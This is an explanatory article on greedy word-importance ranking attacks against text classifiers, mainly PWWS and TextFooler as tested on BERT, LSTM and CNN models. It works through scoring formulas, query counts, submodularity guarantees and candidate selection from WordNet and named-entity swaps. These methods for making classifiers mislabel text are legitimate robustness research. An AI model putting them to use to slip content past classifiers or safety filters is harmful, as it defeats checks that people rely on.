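# Greedy word-importance ranking attacks on text classifiers, including PWWS and TextFooler

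## Text classifiers and what it means to attack one

A text classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a piece of text. Examples include spam filters and programs that sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. A greedy word-importance ranking attack tries to make a classifier mislabel a text. The attacker submits altered copies of the text to find out which words the prediction depends on, then replaces those words one at a time with near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. "Greedy" means that the attack takes the best replacement available at each step and never revises it.

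The two best-known versions date from 2019. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) introduced PWWS in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* and tested it on BERT, a language model from Google. BERT's accuracy fell to between 4% and 14% on standard tests of sentiment, news topic and entailment. Because the method is so crude, this result raises the questions of why it worked and how much anyone can conclude about BERT from it.

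### What a classifier outputs

*Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) describes text classification as assigning predefined categories to free-text documents. For a text x, a neural classifier computes a probability P(y|x) for every possible label y, with the probabilities adding up to 1, and predicts the label with the highest probability. With two labels, the prediction changes when the probability of the current label drops below one half, but with three or more, the predicted label's probability can be well below one half.

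Three kinds of classification matter here.

- **Sentiment classification** sorts opinions into positive and negative. A film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot" is negative.
- **Topic classification** sorts texts by subject. A news item headed "seoul allies calm on nuclear shock", about South Korean scientists who had enriched uranium, goes under science and technology.
- **Textual entailment** takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks how they relate. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch". If the hypothesis might be true or might not, the label is neutral.

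### The victim models

Researchers call the classifier under attack the victim model. Three types recur in this literature.

The word-level convolutional network (CNN) comes from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014). It turns each word into a vector (a list of numbers) and slides filters over short windows of neighbouring words. It keeps only each filter's strongest response in the text, and a final softmax layer turns those responses into probabilities. Jin and colleagues used windows of three, four and five words, with 100 filters for each size.

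An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates an internal state after each one. The version that Jin and colleagues attacked processes the text in both directions.

BERT is much larger. The smaller of its two main sizes, which Jin and colleagues used, has 110 million parameters. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first trained it on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the word pieces at random and adjusting the network to predict them from the context on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, one adds a single output layer and continues training all the parameters on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. The CNN and the LSTM start from ready-made word vectors and learn everything else from the labelled examples, so one would expect BERT to be harder to attack. For entailment, Jin and colleagues replaced the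 CNN and LSTM with InferSent and ESIM, two networks built for pairs of sentences.

### The datasets

Text length affects most aspects of these attacks, including how many words there are to choose from and how noticeable one swap is. The lengths below are averages from TextFooler's tests.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | One-sentence film reviews | Positive, negative | 20 |
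| IMDB | Full film reviews | Positive, negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | Positive, negative | 152 |
| AG News | Headline plus short description | World, sports, business, science/technology | 43 |
| SNLI | Sentence pairs written from photo captions | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 8 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence pairs from ten genres | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | 11 to 12 |

The entailment lengths count only the hypothesis. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, reports a mean of 8.3 tokens for hypotheses and 14.1 for premises. Attacks usually leave the premise unchanged, so the attacker has about eight words to work with, some of them function words such as "the" and "is". MultiNLI has two figures because *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*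 (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) provides two test sets. The "matched" set draws on the five genres in the training data, and the "mismatched" set draws on five others.

The sentiment datasets are simpler. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB, has 25,000 strongly worded reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. In the Yelp dataset, reviews with one or two stars count as negative and those with four or five count as positive.

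Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB, AG News and a set of Yahoo! Answers questions in ten topics. They report average lengths of 325.6 words for IMDB and 278.6 for AG News, which differ from TextFooler's figures. The AG News figure cannot be a word count, because *Evolving Character-Level DenseNet Architectures using Genetic Programming* (2020) puts the average AG News text at 236 characters, which fits TextFooler's 43 words well.

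### What counts as an adversarial example

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition, where shifting many pixels of a correctly classified picture by amounts too small to see can change the model's prediction. Ren and colleagues apply the usual definition to text almost unchanged. An adversarial example is x\* = x + Δx, where the predicted label for x\* differs from the one for x and the size of the change, ‖Δx‖, is below some limit ε.

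If ε is small enough, nobody can see the change to a picture. Words are discrete, so there is no way to move "terrible" by one percent. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that every change to a text is perceptible and that replacing one word can drastically alter what a document means. The size of a change can be measured by counting the replaced words, but this count is a poor guide to how much the meaning has changed. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example from Shakespeare, in which comparing thee to a winter's day instead of a summer's day changes only one word, but the line is no longer a compliment.

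So for text the limit on size has to become a requirement of sameness. Jin and colleagues write it as two conditions, F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε, where F gives the predicted label and Sim is some measure of how similar two texts are. Behind Sim stand three demands:

1. People would still give the altered text the same label.
2. It means the same as the original.
3. It reads as natural, grammatical language.

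Ren and colleagues also rule out misspellings because a spell checker would undo them. Morris and colleagues add that in some settings a reader should not suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails this test, although its meaning and grammar are fine.

A changed prediction counts as an error only if the correct label has stayed the same. Preserving a text's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Entailment poses a different problem, because a small change in meaning can change the correct label. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise is that a kid in a red hat is running. This entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", so a model that switches from entailment to neutral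 after that swap is correct.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm (a search that combines and mutates many altered texts at once) to attack the review with the terrible acting, which an LSTM had labelled negative with 78.0% confidence. They changed the three uses of "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" to "regarded" and "kids" to "youngsters". The LSTM then labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. In an entailment pair about a runner heading for the finish line, they changed "runner" to "racer" in the hypothesis, and the prediction went from entailment (86%) to contradiction (43%). The two sentences don't contradict each other, even if not every runner is a racer. PWWS changed only one word in the Seoul story, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic", and a character-level CNN switched its label from science and technology (74%) to world news (87%).

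No program can directly check what label people would give a text, so the attacks use automatic filters instead. Assessing how well these filters work requires human ratings and dictionary checks.

### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the victim model has its weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input. Gradients are attractive because, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a single backward pass covers all the words at once. The estimate is rough because replacing a word is not a small change, and an attacker without the model's weights cannot compute it.

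PWWS and TextFooler assume only *score-based black-box access*, which means the attacker can submit any text and get back the model's probabilities, without knowing its weights or gradients. Each submitted text is one *query*, and researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it makes.

Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, consider even access to scores unrealistic and assume that the attacker sees only the predicted label. Suppose a swap lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.80. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the swap helped and can build on it, but one who sees only the label gets "positive" both times and learns almost nothing. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore start by replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms until the label flips, giving up once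 they have changed 30% of the text. They then restore as many of the original words as they can while keeping the wrong prediction.

Ranking attacks in their usual form cannot work when a classifier returns only a label, because they rank words by small differences in the classifier's probabilities. Their results describe how a classifier behaves when the attacker can see those probabilities. An outsider could attack a commercial service this way only if the service returns them.

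### Measuring success

Researchers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. *After-attack accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changed. Researchers normally attack only the inputs that the model classified correctly, since there is no point in attacking a text it already gets wrong.

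TextFooler against BERT on MR shows how to convert one into the other. Jin and colleagues drew 1,000 test sentences. BERT classified 86.0% of them correctly before the attack and 11.5% after it, or 860 sentences and then 115. The attack therefore flipped 745 of the 860 it could flip, a success rate of 86.6%. In general:

success rate = (original accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / original accuracy

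To go the other way, multiply the original accuracy by one minus the success rate: 86.0% × (1 − 0.866) gives 11.5% again.

Morris and colleagues list success rates for TextFooler against BERT of 86.6% on MR, 85.0% on IMDB and 93.2% on Yelp, exactly what the formula gives for Jin and colleagues' accuracies. For entailment, they list 94.5% on SNLI and 95.1% on MultiNLI, but the published accuracies give 95.5% on SNLI and 88.7% on the matched MultiNLI set.

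Papers also report the *perturbed-word rate*, the share of a text's words that the attack replaced, because neither of the other two measures reflects how much of the text changed. Three replacements give a rate of 15% in a 20-word MR sentence and 1.4% in a 215-word IMDB review.

### The size of the search

The number of ways to combine permitted replacements grows exponentially with the length of the text, which makes it impractical to try them all on long texts. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives the count. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, every position has T + 1 options, including the original word. That makes (T + 1)^W combinations, or (T + 1)^W − 1 excluding the unaltered text.

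Take the three-word review "great character interaction" and allow two replacements per word:

- great: terrific, superb
- character: role, personality
- interaction: interplay, exchange

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, including the original review, so 26 are altered. Six of them change one word, twelve change two and eight change all three. An attacker could submit all 26 in a moment.

The number of possible altered versions grows quickly with the length of the text. With five replacements per word, an eight-word SNLI hypothesis has about 1.7 million altered versions, and a 20-word MR sentence has about 3.7 × 10^15. Testing every version of the MR sentence at a thousand queries a second would take about 116,000 years. For an average IMDB review, the number of versions has 168 digits. Real attacks have somewhat fewer versions to search, because many words have no acceptable replacement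 and filters remove more candidates, but exhaustive search is still infeasible for anything longer than a short sentence.

Ranking attacks get around this in two steps. The attacker first gives every word an *importance score*, which measures how much that word affects the probability of the correct label, and sorts the words from highest to lowest. The attacker then goes down the list, replacing each word with the candidate that most lowers the correct label's probability and keeping that replacement, until the prediction changes or the words run out. PWWS and TextFooler both follow this plan, but they differ in how they compute the scores and where they get the replacements.

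Jin and colleagues justify ranking words by importance with the observation that only some keywords strongly influence a prediction. If so, replacing those words first should flip the label after few swaps, which requires fewer queries and leaves most of the text unchanged. However, the attack sets the order using scores measured on the original text and doesn't update it, even when an early swap changes how much the remaining words matter.

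## How words are scored, and what ranking saves in theory

To measure how much a prediction depends on a word, an attacker can submit the text without that word and see how far the probability of the correct label falls. TextFooler deletes the word. PWWS replaces it with a token that stands for an unknown word, then combines the result with a test of the possible replacements. A made-up classifier small enough to check by hand shows that this difference can change which word the attack replaces first.

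The classifier reads the four-word review "great film, clever script", gives every word a weight and computes

P(positive) = σ(sum of the word weights − 0.5)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Deleted and unknown words weigh 0. The attacker has two candidate replacements for each word.

| Word | Weight | Candidates and their weights |
|---|---|---|
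| great | 2.0 | terrific 1.8, big 0.3 |
| film | 0.1 | movie 0.1, picture 0 |
| clever | 1.2 | smart 1.0, cunning −2.0 |
| script | 0 | screenplay 0.1, book 0 |

The weights add up to 3.3, so P(positive) = σ(2.8) = 0.943. The label flips once they add up to less than 0.5.

### From explaining predictions to attacking them

Researchers first erased words to explain a model's decisions. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, removed pieces of a network's input, including single words, to see which ones it relied on. Write L for −log P(correct label), a penalty that grows as the probability falls. The importance of a word is the relative change in this penalty when the word disappears:

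importance = (L without the word − L) / L

The score for a word is the average over all test texts that contain it. The published formula reverses the two terms in the numerator, but the reported scores follow the sign used here. For a bidirectional LSTM trained on film reviews, "masterpiece" scored 104 and "dreadful" 44. Some words scored below zero. In the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", erasing "revelatory" raised the model's confidence in the correct label, giving a score of −0.90.

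In the toy review, L is 0.059. It rises to 0.371 without "great" and to 0.184 without "clever", so their importances are 5.3 and 2.1. The logarithm and the division don't change the order of words within a single text, because the full text's L is the same for every word and the order depends only on the probability that remains after each word is erased. An attack can therefore rank words by the plain difference in probability.

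Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Finding it exactly requires trying every combination, so they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to choose the words, with a reward of 1/|D| for removing a set D that flipped the label. This method is close to an attack, except that the shortened text doesn't have to read naturally or keep its meaning.

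*Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples* (Samanta and Mehta, 2017) moved from explanation to attack. Its algorithm already follows the plan of a ranking attack. At each word, it may delete an adverb, insert one before an adjective, or replace the word with a synonym, a typo that happens to be a real word ("good" to "god"), or a keyword typical of the film's genre. On IMDB, the attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 74.5% to 32.6%. Deleting every word of a long review in turn took too long, so Samanta and Mehta estimated each word's contribution from gradients instead.

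Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, did without gradients. Their attack, DeepWordBug, ranks words using only the classifier's outputs and then misspells the top ones, turning "Artist" into "Artsit", for instance. They proposed four scores. The one that PWWS later used, under the name word saliency, compares the text with a copy in which the unknown token replaces the word:

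Replace-1 score = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

where F is the classifier's output for the predicted label. For a word-level classifier under DeepWordBug, this score is nearly exact. Such a classifier has a fixed dictionary and treats anything outside it as unknown, so "Artsit" and the unknown token look the same to it. The ranking therefore measures the very change that the attack is about to make, at least for the first word. Misspelling the highest-scoring words cut a bidirectional LSTM's accuracy by 63% on average over eight datasets, against 7% for words picked at random. An attack that uses synonyms has no such luck, because the classifier usually knows the synonym and gives it a weight of its own.

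The other scores in DeepWordBug use fragments of the text. The temporal head score is the change in output when the word joins everything before it, and the temporal tail score is the change when it joins everything after it:

head score = F(x₁, …, xᵢ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

tail score = F(xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁, …, xₙ)

The combined score is the head score plus λ times the tail score, where λ is a constant that the attacker sets. A recurrent network that reads from left to right can compute all the head scores in one pass, but an attacker who sees only final outputs has to submit each fragment separately.

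Scoring words on fragments can rank them differently from scoring them on whole texts. In the toy review, "clever" has a higher tail score than "great" (0.291 against 0.253), although "great" has the larger weight. This is because "great" is added to a fragment that is already favourable, where the sigmoid has begun to flatten, so the same weight moves the probability less than it would in the fragment with no opinion to which "clever" is added.

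### The deletion score in TextFooler

TextFooler's importance score has two cases. Let Y be the correct label, F_Y the probability of Y, and X∖w the text without the word w. If the prediction is still Y after the deletion, the score is the drop in probability:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, Jin and colleagues add the rise in the probability of Z:

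I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

With two labels, as in sentiment classification, the extra term never changes the order, so TextFooler ranks words by the plain drop in F_Y. The term doubles the score of any word whose deletion flips the label, because Z gains whatever probability Y loses. Those words already have the largest drops, since only they take F_Y below one half, so doubling their scores keeps them on top.

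With three or more labels, the term can matter. Suppose a three-label classifier gives a text probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the first label is correct. The table shows the effect of deleting each of three words, A, B and C. The last column uses Samanta and Mehta's formula, which resembles TextFooler's except that the score is F_Y(X) + F_Z(X∖w) when the label flips.

| Deleted word | Probabilities afterwards | Plain drop | TextFooler | Samanta and Mehta |
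|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47, 0.48, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.45, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Only deleting A flips the label. The plain drop ranks A last, TextFooler's formula moves it ahead of B, and Samanta and Mehta's formula ranks it first. Samanta and Mehta's formula always ranks words whose deletion flips the label above the other words, because F_Y(X) alone is at least as large as any possible drop. TextFooler's formula also favors these words, but less strongly.

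For the toy review, the deletion scores are:

- great: 0.943 − σ(0.8) = 0.253
- clever: 0.943 − σ(1.6) = 0.111
- film: 0.943 − σ(2.7) = 0.006
- script: 0

Deletion and the unknown token give identical scores here because both set the weight to 0, but their scores can differ in real classifiers. Deleting a word makes its neighbours adjacent, so "not very good" becomes "not good", and a CNN's filters then cover word combinations that were not in the original. The unknown token keeps every other word in its place, but the classifier has learned a vector for that token, which may favour one of the labels. Roth and colleagues list two other replacements from the literature, a vector of zeros and a mask token, and describe such tokens as neutral only in theory.

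### The PWWS score

Ren and colleagues compute two numbers for every word. The first is the unknown-token score, or saliency:

S(x, wᵢ) = P(y|x) − P(y|x̂ᵢ)

where y is the correct label and x̂ᵢ is the text with the unknown token in position i. The other is the drop in probability from the word's best replacement. PWWS puts each candidate into the original text, keeps the one that lowers P(y) the most, and calls the resulting text xᵢ\*:

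ΔPᵢ\* = P(y|x) − P(y|xᵢ\*)

The ranking score multiplies them, after passing the saliencies through a softmax:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ\*, with softmax(S)ᵢ = e^(Sᵢ) / (e^(S₁) + … + e^(Sₙ))

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1, and it also flattens them a great deal. For any two words i and j in the same text, P(y|x) cancels out of the difference between their saliencies:

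Sᵢ − Sⱼ = P(y|x̂ⱼ) − P(y|x̂ᵢ)

Both terms on the right are probabilities, so Sᵢ − Sⱼ lies between −1 and 1. The ratio of the two softmax weights is e^(Sᵢ − Sⱼ), so no word can have more than e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of another. If one word's best replacement causes a drop more than 2.72 times as large as another's, that word ranks above the other whatever their saliencies.

That bound is also loose. The ratio approaches it only when replacing one word with the unknown token leaves the probability near 1 and replacing another takes it almost to 0. In the toy review the largest ratio is e^0.253 = 1.29. When a long text contains many words that support the label, removing any single one may barely move the probability. The weights are then all close to 1/n, and PWWS sorts the words almost entirely by ΔP\*.

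| Word | S | Softmax weight | Best replacement | ΔP\* | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.253 | 0.292 | big | 0.192 | 0.056 |
| film | 0.006 | 0.228 | picture | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| clever | 0.111 | 0.253 | cunning | 0.541 | 0.137 |
| script | 0 | 0.227 | book | 0 | 0 |

"Clever" has less than half the saliency of "great", but its best replacement does nearly three times the damage, so PWWS ranks it first.

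Yoo and colleagues describe the PWWS score as the product of the two drops, without mentioning the softmax. A plain product can rank words differently. Suppose "script" had another candidate replacement with a weight of −2.0. The saliency of "script" is 0, so a plain product would also be 0, and the word would stay at the bottom of the ranking despite its damaging replacement. Under the softmax formula, "script" scores 0.057 and moves just ahead of "great". The deletion score cannot find words like this because it measures how much a word currently supports the correct label, not how strongly a replacement might oppose it.

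### Both attacks on the toy review

An attack that ranks words by deletion starts with one query for the original text and four for the deletions. "Great" ranks first. Replacing it with "terrific" lowers the probability of the positive label to 0.931, and "big" lowers it to 0.750, so the attack uses "big". The label is still positive, so the attack moves on to "clever". Replacing that with "smart" gives 0.711, and "cunning" gives 0.109, which flips the label. The result is "big film, cunning script", after two swaps and nine queries.

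PWWS also uses one query on the original and four on the unknown tokens. It then tests all eight candidates before ranking the words, for a total of 13 queries. "Clever" ranks first, and replacing it with "cunning" brings the probability to 0.401, which ends the attack after one swap. PWWS already submitted "great film, cunning script" while testing candidates, so it needs no further query if it saved the result.

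Going through the review in its written order, without ranking, would take only seven queries. The attack would replace "great" with "big", then "film" with "picture", and finally "clever" with "cunning". It would avoid the four deletion queries and use two on "film", but it would change three of the four words. Ranking therefore sometimes reduces the number of replaced words but not the number of queries. Scoring takes one query per word, and each word the attack can then skip saves one query per candidate. In a 20-word sentence with five candidates per word, the attack has to skip four words to make up for the 20 scoring queries.

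Full greedy search tries every replacement at every position before each swap. On this review it uses nine queries, one for the original and eight for the candidates, and stops after one swap because it finds "cunning" in the first round. It uses fewer queries here than PWWS and fewer swaps than deletion ranking, but it needs many more queries on longer texts.

### What each method costs

Let W be the number of words, T the number of candidates for each word and k the number of swaps before the label flips. If every word that the attack visits receives a replacement, the query counts are:

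- **deletion ranking:** 1 + W + kT
- **PWWS:** 1 + W + WT + (k − 1)
- **full greedy search:** 1 + WT + (W − 1)T + …, with one term for each of the k rounds

PWWS needs the final k − 1 queries to check the label after its second and later swaps. In the worst case, where an attack replaces every word, deletion ranking and PWWS both need on the order of W·T queries, while full greedy search needs on the order of W²·T, as Yoo and colleagues set out. Doubling the length of a text therefore doubles the number of queries for ranking and quadruples it for full greedy search. This is what Jin and colleagues mean when they call TextFooler's complexity linear in text length.

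TextFooler's kind of ranking usually tests far fewer candidates than PWWS, though the worst-case figures don't show this. Deletion ranking tests candidates only for the words it reaches, so T is multiplied by k rather than W, and k is usually much smaller. PWWS needs ΔP\* to compute H, so it has to test every candidate for every word, including words it will never replace. The table assumes five candidates per word and the same number of swaps for all three methods.

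| Text | Swaps | Deletion ranking | PWWS | Full greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-word sentence | 3 | 36 | 123 | 286 |
| 215-word review | 10 | 266 | 1,300 | 10,526 |

PWWS's pass through the candidates takes the same work as the first round of full greedy search. If a single swap flips the label, full greedy search stops after that round, while PWWS has made W extra queries to score words by replacing them with the unknown token. The pseudocode that Yoo and colleagues give for ranking attacks adds more queries, because it tests each word's candidates again on the current text when it reaches that word. In their experiments, PWWS made more queries than full greedy search in 8 of 15 comparisons.

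### When a fixed order works

An attack can safely keep its initial word order if the effects of the swaps add up. In the toy classifier, they add up in the number inside the sigmoid, though not in the probability. Replacing "clever" with "cunning" lowers that number by 3.2 whatever the other words are, and replacing "great" with "big" lowers it by 1.7. The best set of k swaps is therefore the k swaps that each lower the number most, so sorting them once is enough. These swaps also lower the probability most, because a larger reduction inside the sigmoid always gives a lower probability.

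With additive effects, sorting by ΔP\* alone gives the fewest possible swaps. The saliency factor in PWWS can't improve on that order, but it can make it worse when two words have similar values of ΔP\*. To match that order's swap count, deletion ranking also needs the words with the most weight to be the ones that lose the most when replaced. "Great" has more weight than "clever" (2.0 against 1.2), but its best replacement keeps 0.3 of it, while "cunning", the replacement for "clever", has a weight well below zero. Deletion ranking therefore needs a second swap here, even though the classifier is additive.

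Gradient scores depend on stronger assumptions. Roth and colleagues say these scores assume that the model's loss is close to linear around the text and that all other features stay fixed while one is evaluated. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, though the search usually succeeds anyway. Deletion and unknown-token scores don't need the linear approximation because they are computed from the model's real outputs, but they still hold every other word fixed.

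Real classifiers depart from additivity in several ways. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "moving", and either word alone is enough to keep P(positive) at 0.95. Deleting just one leaves the probability unchanged, so both words score 0 and rank below words that shift it by only 0.01. If replacing just one also leaves the probability unchanged, TextFooler can't succeed by replacing the two in turn. It accepts a replacement only if the probability falls or the label flips, so it rejects both swaps. PWWS has no such condition. It inserts its chosen replacements in order until the label changes, so it can eventually replace both words, though probably after changing much of the rest of the review.

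Phrases cause the reverse problem. In "top notch", deleting either word breaks the phrase, so both can score highly. Once the attack has replaced "top", "notch" may carry no sentiment, but it keeps its high rank, so the attack targets it next. Full greedy search would rescore both words after the first swap and target a different word.

Negation can reverse a word's effect on the classifier's prediction. A classifier may treat "hardly dull" as praise. If the attack replaces "hardly" with a word that the classifier doesn't recognise as a negation, "dull" then lowers the probability of a positive label, and the attacker would do best to leave it in place. TextFooler tests its candidates for "dull" on the current text, so it can use a few queries to reject those that raise this probability. PWWS, as Ren and colleagues specify it, uses the original text to choose both the order of the words and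 the replacement for each one. It therefore replaces "dull" with a word it chose while "hardly" was still in place, which may raise the probability again.

### What theory guarantees for greedy search

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. In their setting, an attacker may change at most m words and wants to maximise the classifier's output for a chosen wrong label. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. Each number becomes the value of one word, every replacement has the value 0, and the classifier's output depends on how close the total is to the target. A method that always found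 the best attack could therefore solve the subset-sum problem too.

Choosing which positions to change is easy if a linear approximation based on the gradient describes the classifier well. Each position then contributes a fixed amount, so the attacker can pick the m best directly. Lei and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for text, because the vectors of two synonyms can lie far apart.

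They propose a weaker condition called submodularity, which amounts to diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the highest output for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function f is submodular if, for every set A contained in a larger set B and every word w outside B,

f(A ∪ {w}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {w}) − f(B)

In other words, being allowed to change one more word helps at most as much after other changes as it does before them. "Top notch" fits this pattern, but "superb" and "moving" violate it because the first swap gains nothing and the second produces the entire gain.

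If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. At any point in the search, making all m changes in the best solution would close the gap between the current value and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those changes would close at least 1/m of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, and this fraction is never more than 1/e.

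The 63% guarantee requires each step to take the best gain available at that moment, so the search has to measure the gains again after each change. The guarantee doesn't cover ranking attacks, which skip this remeasuring to save queries. Suppose the attacker may change three words. Words A, B and C each raise the wrong label's score by 0.30, but changing all three raises it no further than changing one. Words D and E each add 0.25 regardless of the rest. This problem is submodular, yet an attack with a fixed order takes A, B and C and gains 0.30, while greedy search takes A, D and E and gains 0.80. In general, choosing the m words with the largest single gains guarantees only 1/m of the best total. Deletion scores don't guarantee even that, because they don't measure the gains from replacements.

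The usual form of full greedy search also differs slightly from the theory. The definition of f(S) assumes the best joint choice of replacements for all the words in S, but the usual search never revisits a replacement. This makes no difference if the best replacement for each word doesn't depend on how the other words are replaced.

Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of network. The first is a simplified version of the word-level CNN, with these conditions:

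- The network has no dropout and no softmax layer, so f concerns a raw score instead of a probability.
- The filter windows don't overlap.
- All the weights in the output layer are zero or positive.
- The attacker uses only replacements that don't lower the response of any filter.

The proof relies on the network keeping only the strongest response of each filter. A new replacement helps only by the amount its response exceeds the current maximum, and this amount shrinks as other replacements raise the maximum. The usual CNN doesn't meet the proof's conditions, because its filters move one word at a time, so their windows overlap, and ordinary training allows negative output weights.

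The second network is recurrent, and its internal state is a single number. The weight that carries this state forward and the output weight must both be positive, and the activation function must be non-decreasing and concave (it may flatten out but never get steeper). The LSTM that Jin and colleagues attacked has 150 hidden units rather than one. Common activation functions also fail the concavity condition. The sigmoid and tanh are concave only for positive inputs, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, gets steeper at zero.

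Leaving out the softmax makes a difference, as the toy review shows. Replacing "clever" with "cunning" in the original raises the probability of the negative label by 0.541. After "great" has become "big", the same swap raises it by 0.641. Because the gain grows, f is not submodular when it measures probability, even though the effects are additive inside the sigmoid. A fixed order therefore won't necessarily do badly just because the probabilities aren't submodular.

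Lei and colleagues' own attack also ranks words, but it updates the ranking each round. It recomputes the gradients, picks up to five words with the largest gradients and tries combinations of replacements for them. This can find some pairs of words that matter only in combination, but it requires access to the model's gradients.

Neither proof applies to BERT, which is a transformer. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, but leave the question to future work.

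## How PWWS and TextFooler choose replacements

In the toy review, every word came with two candidate replacements, but a real attack has to find its own. PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English words, and doesn't filter them. TextFooler takes a word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors and discards those that fail either of two automatic tests.

### Synonyms from WordNet

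WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and WordNet's only other word for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and for that sense WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate".

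PWWS merges the synonym lists for all of a word's senses without checking which sense the text uses. It therefore accepts both "urge" and "commend" as replacements for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", and picks whichever lowers the probability of the correct class more. The altered texts that Ren and colleagues published contain many synonyms for the wrong sense. In a Yahoo! Answers question about selling Hess trucks at a garage sale, "a good offer" became "a unspoilt offer", and "My Little Pony" became "My Little Jigger", because a pony is also a small measure of spirits.

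### Swapping names and numbers

A dictionary of synonyms is little help with names, so PWWS has another source of candidates for named entities, such as people, places and organisations. The published examples also treat numbers as entities. Let D be the dictionary and D_y the set of entities that occur in texts with the label y. For an entity in a text whose correct label is y, PWWS adds one candidate:

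NE_adv = the most frequent entity of the same type in D − D_y

Taken literally, this rule excludes any entity that occurs in a text with the label y. The examples seem to follow a looser rule. When PWWS attacks negative film reviews, it substitutes the number 7, which Ren and colleagues describe as the most frequent number in the positive class. One of those negative reviews already contains a 7, so the literal rule would exclude that number.

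PWWS can replace a named entity with another of the same type, even though the two are not synonyms. Ren and colleagues say that such a swap changes the meaning only slightly, but one of their own examples seems to contradict this. A reviewer gave a film 1/10, "cause that was the lowest". PWWS changed the score to 7, and a word-level CNN went from about 82% confidence in the negative label to 90% in the positive one. Negative is still the correct label, because the review ends by calling the film "a huge no-no". But the swap removed one of the clearest signs that the review is negative, and a classifier should become more favourable when a score rises from 1 to 7.

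Another example is stronger evidence of a fault in the classifier. A reviewer complained of needing three attempts to get through a film. PWWS changed the number to 7, which if anything makes the complaint worse, but the CNN switched from negative (70%) to positive (79%). The CNN had presumably learned to associate 7 with good reviews, since people who like a film often give it 7 out of 10.

The entity swap requires a collection of labelled texts as well as the victim model's probabilities, because the attacker has to find out which entities are common in which class. An attacker without labelled texts could submit other texts to the victim model and record its predictions, but this would take more queries.

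### The PWWS procedure

With the candidates in place, PWWS works as follows:

1. Compute the saliency of every word.
2. Collect the WordNet synonyms of each word, in any sense. If the word is a named entity, add the entity from the other classes. Skip words that have no candidates.
3. Put each candidate into the original text, one at a time, and query the victim. For each word, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most.
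4. Compute H for each word and sort the words from highest to lowest.
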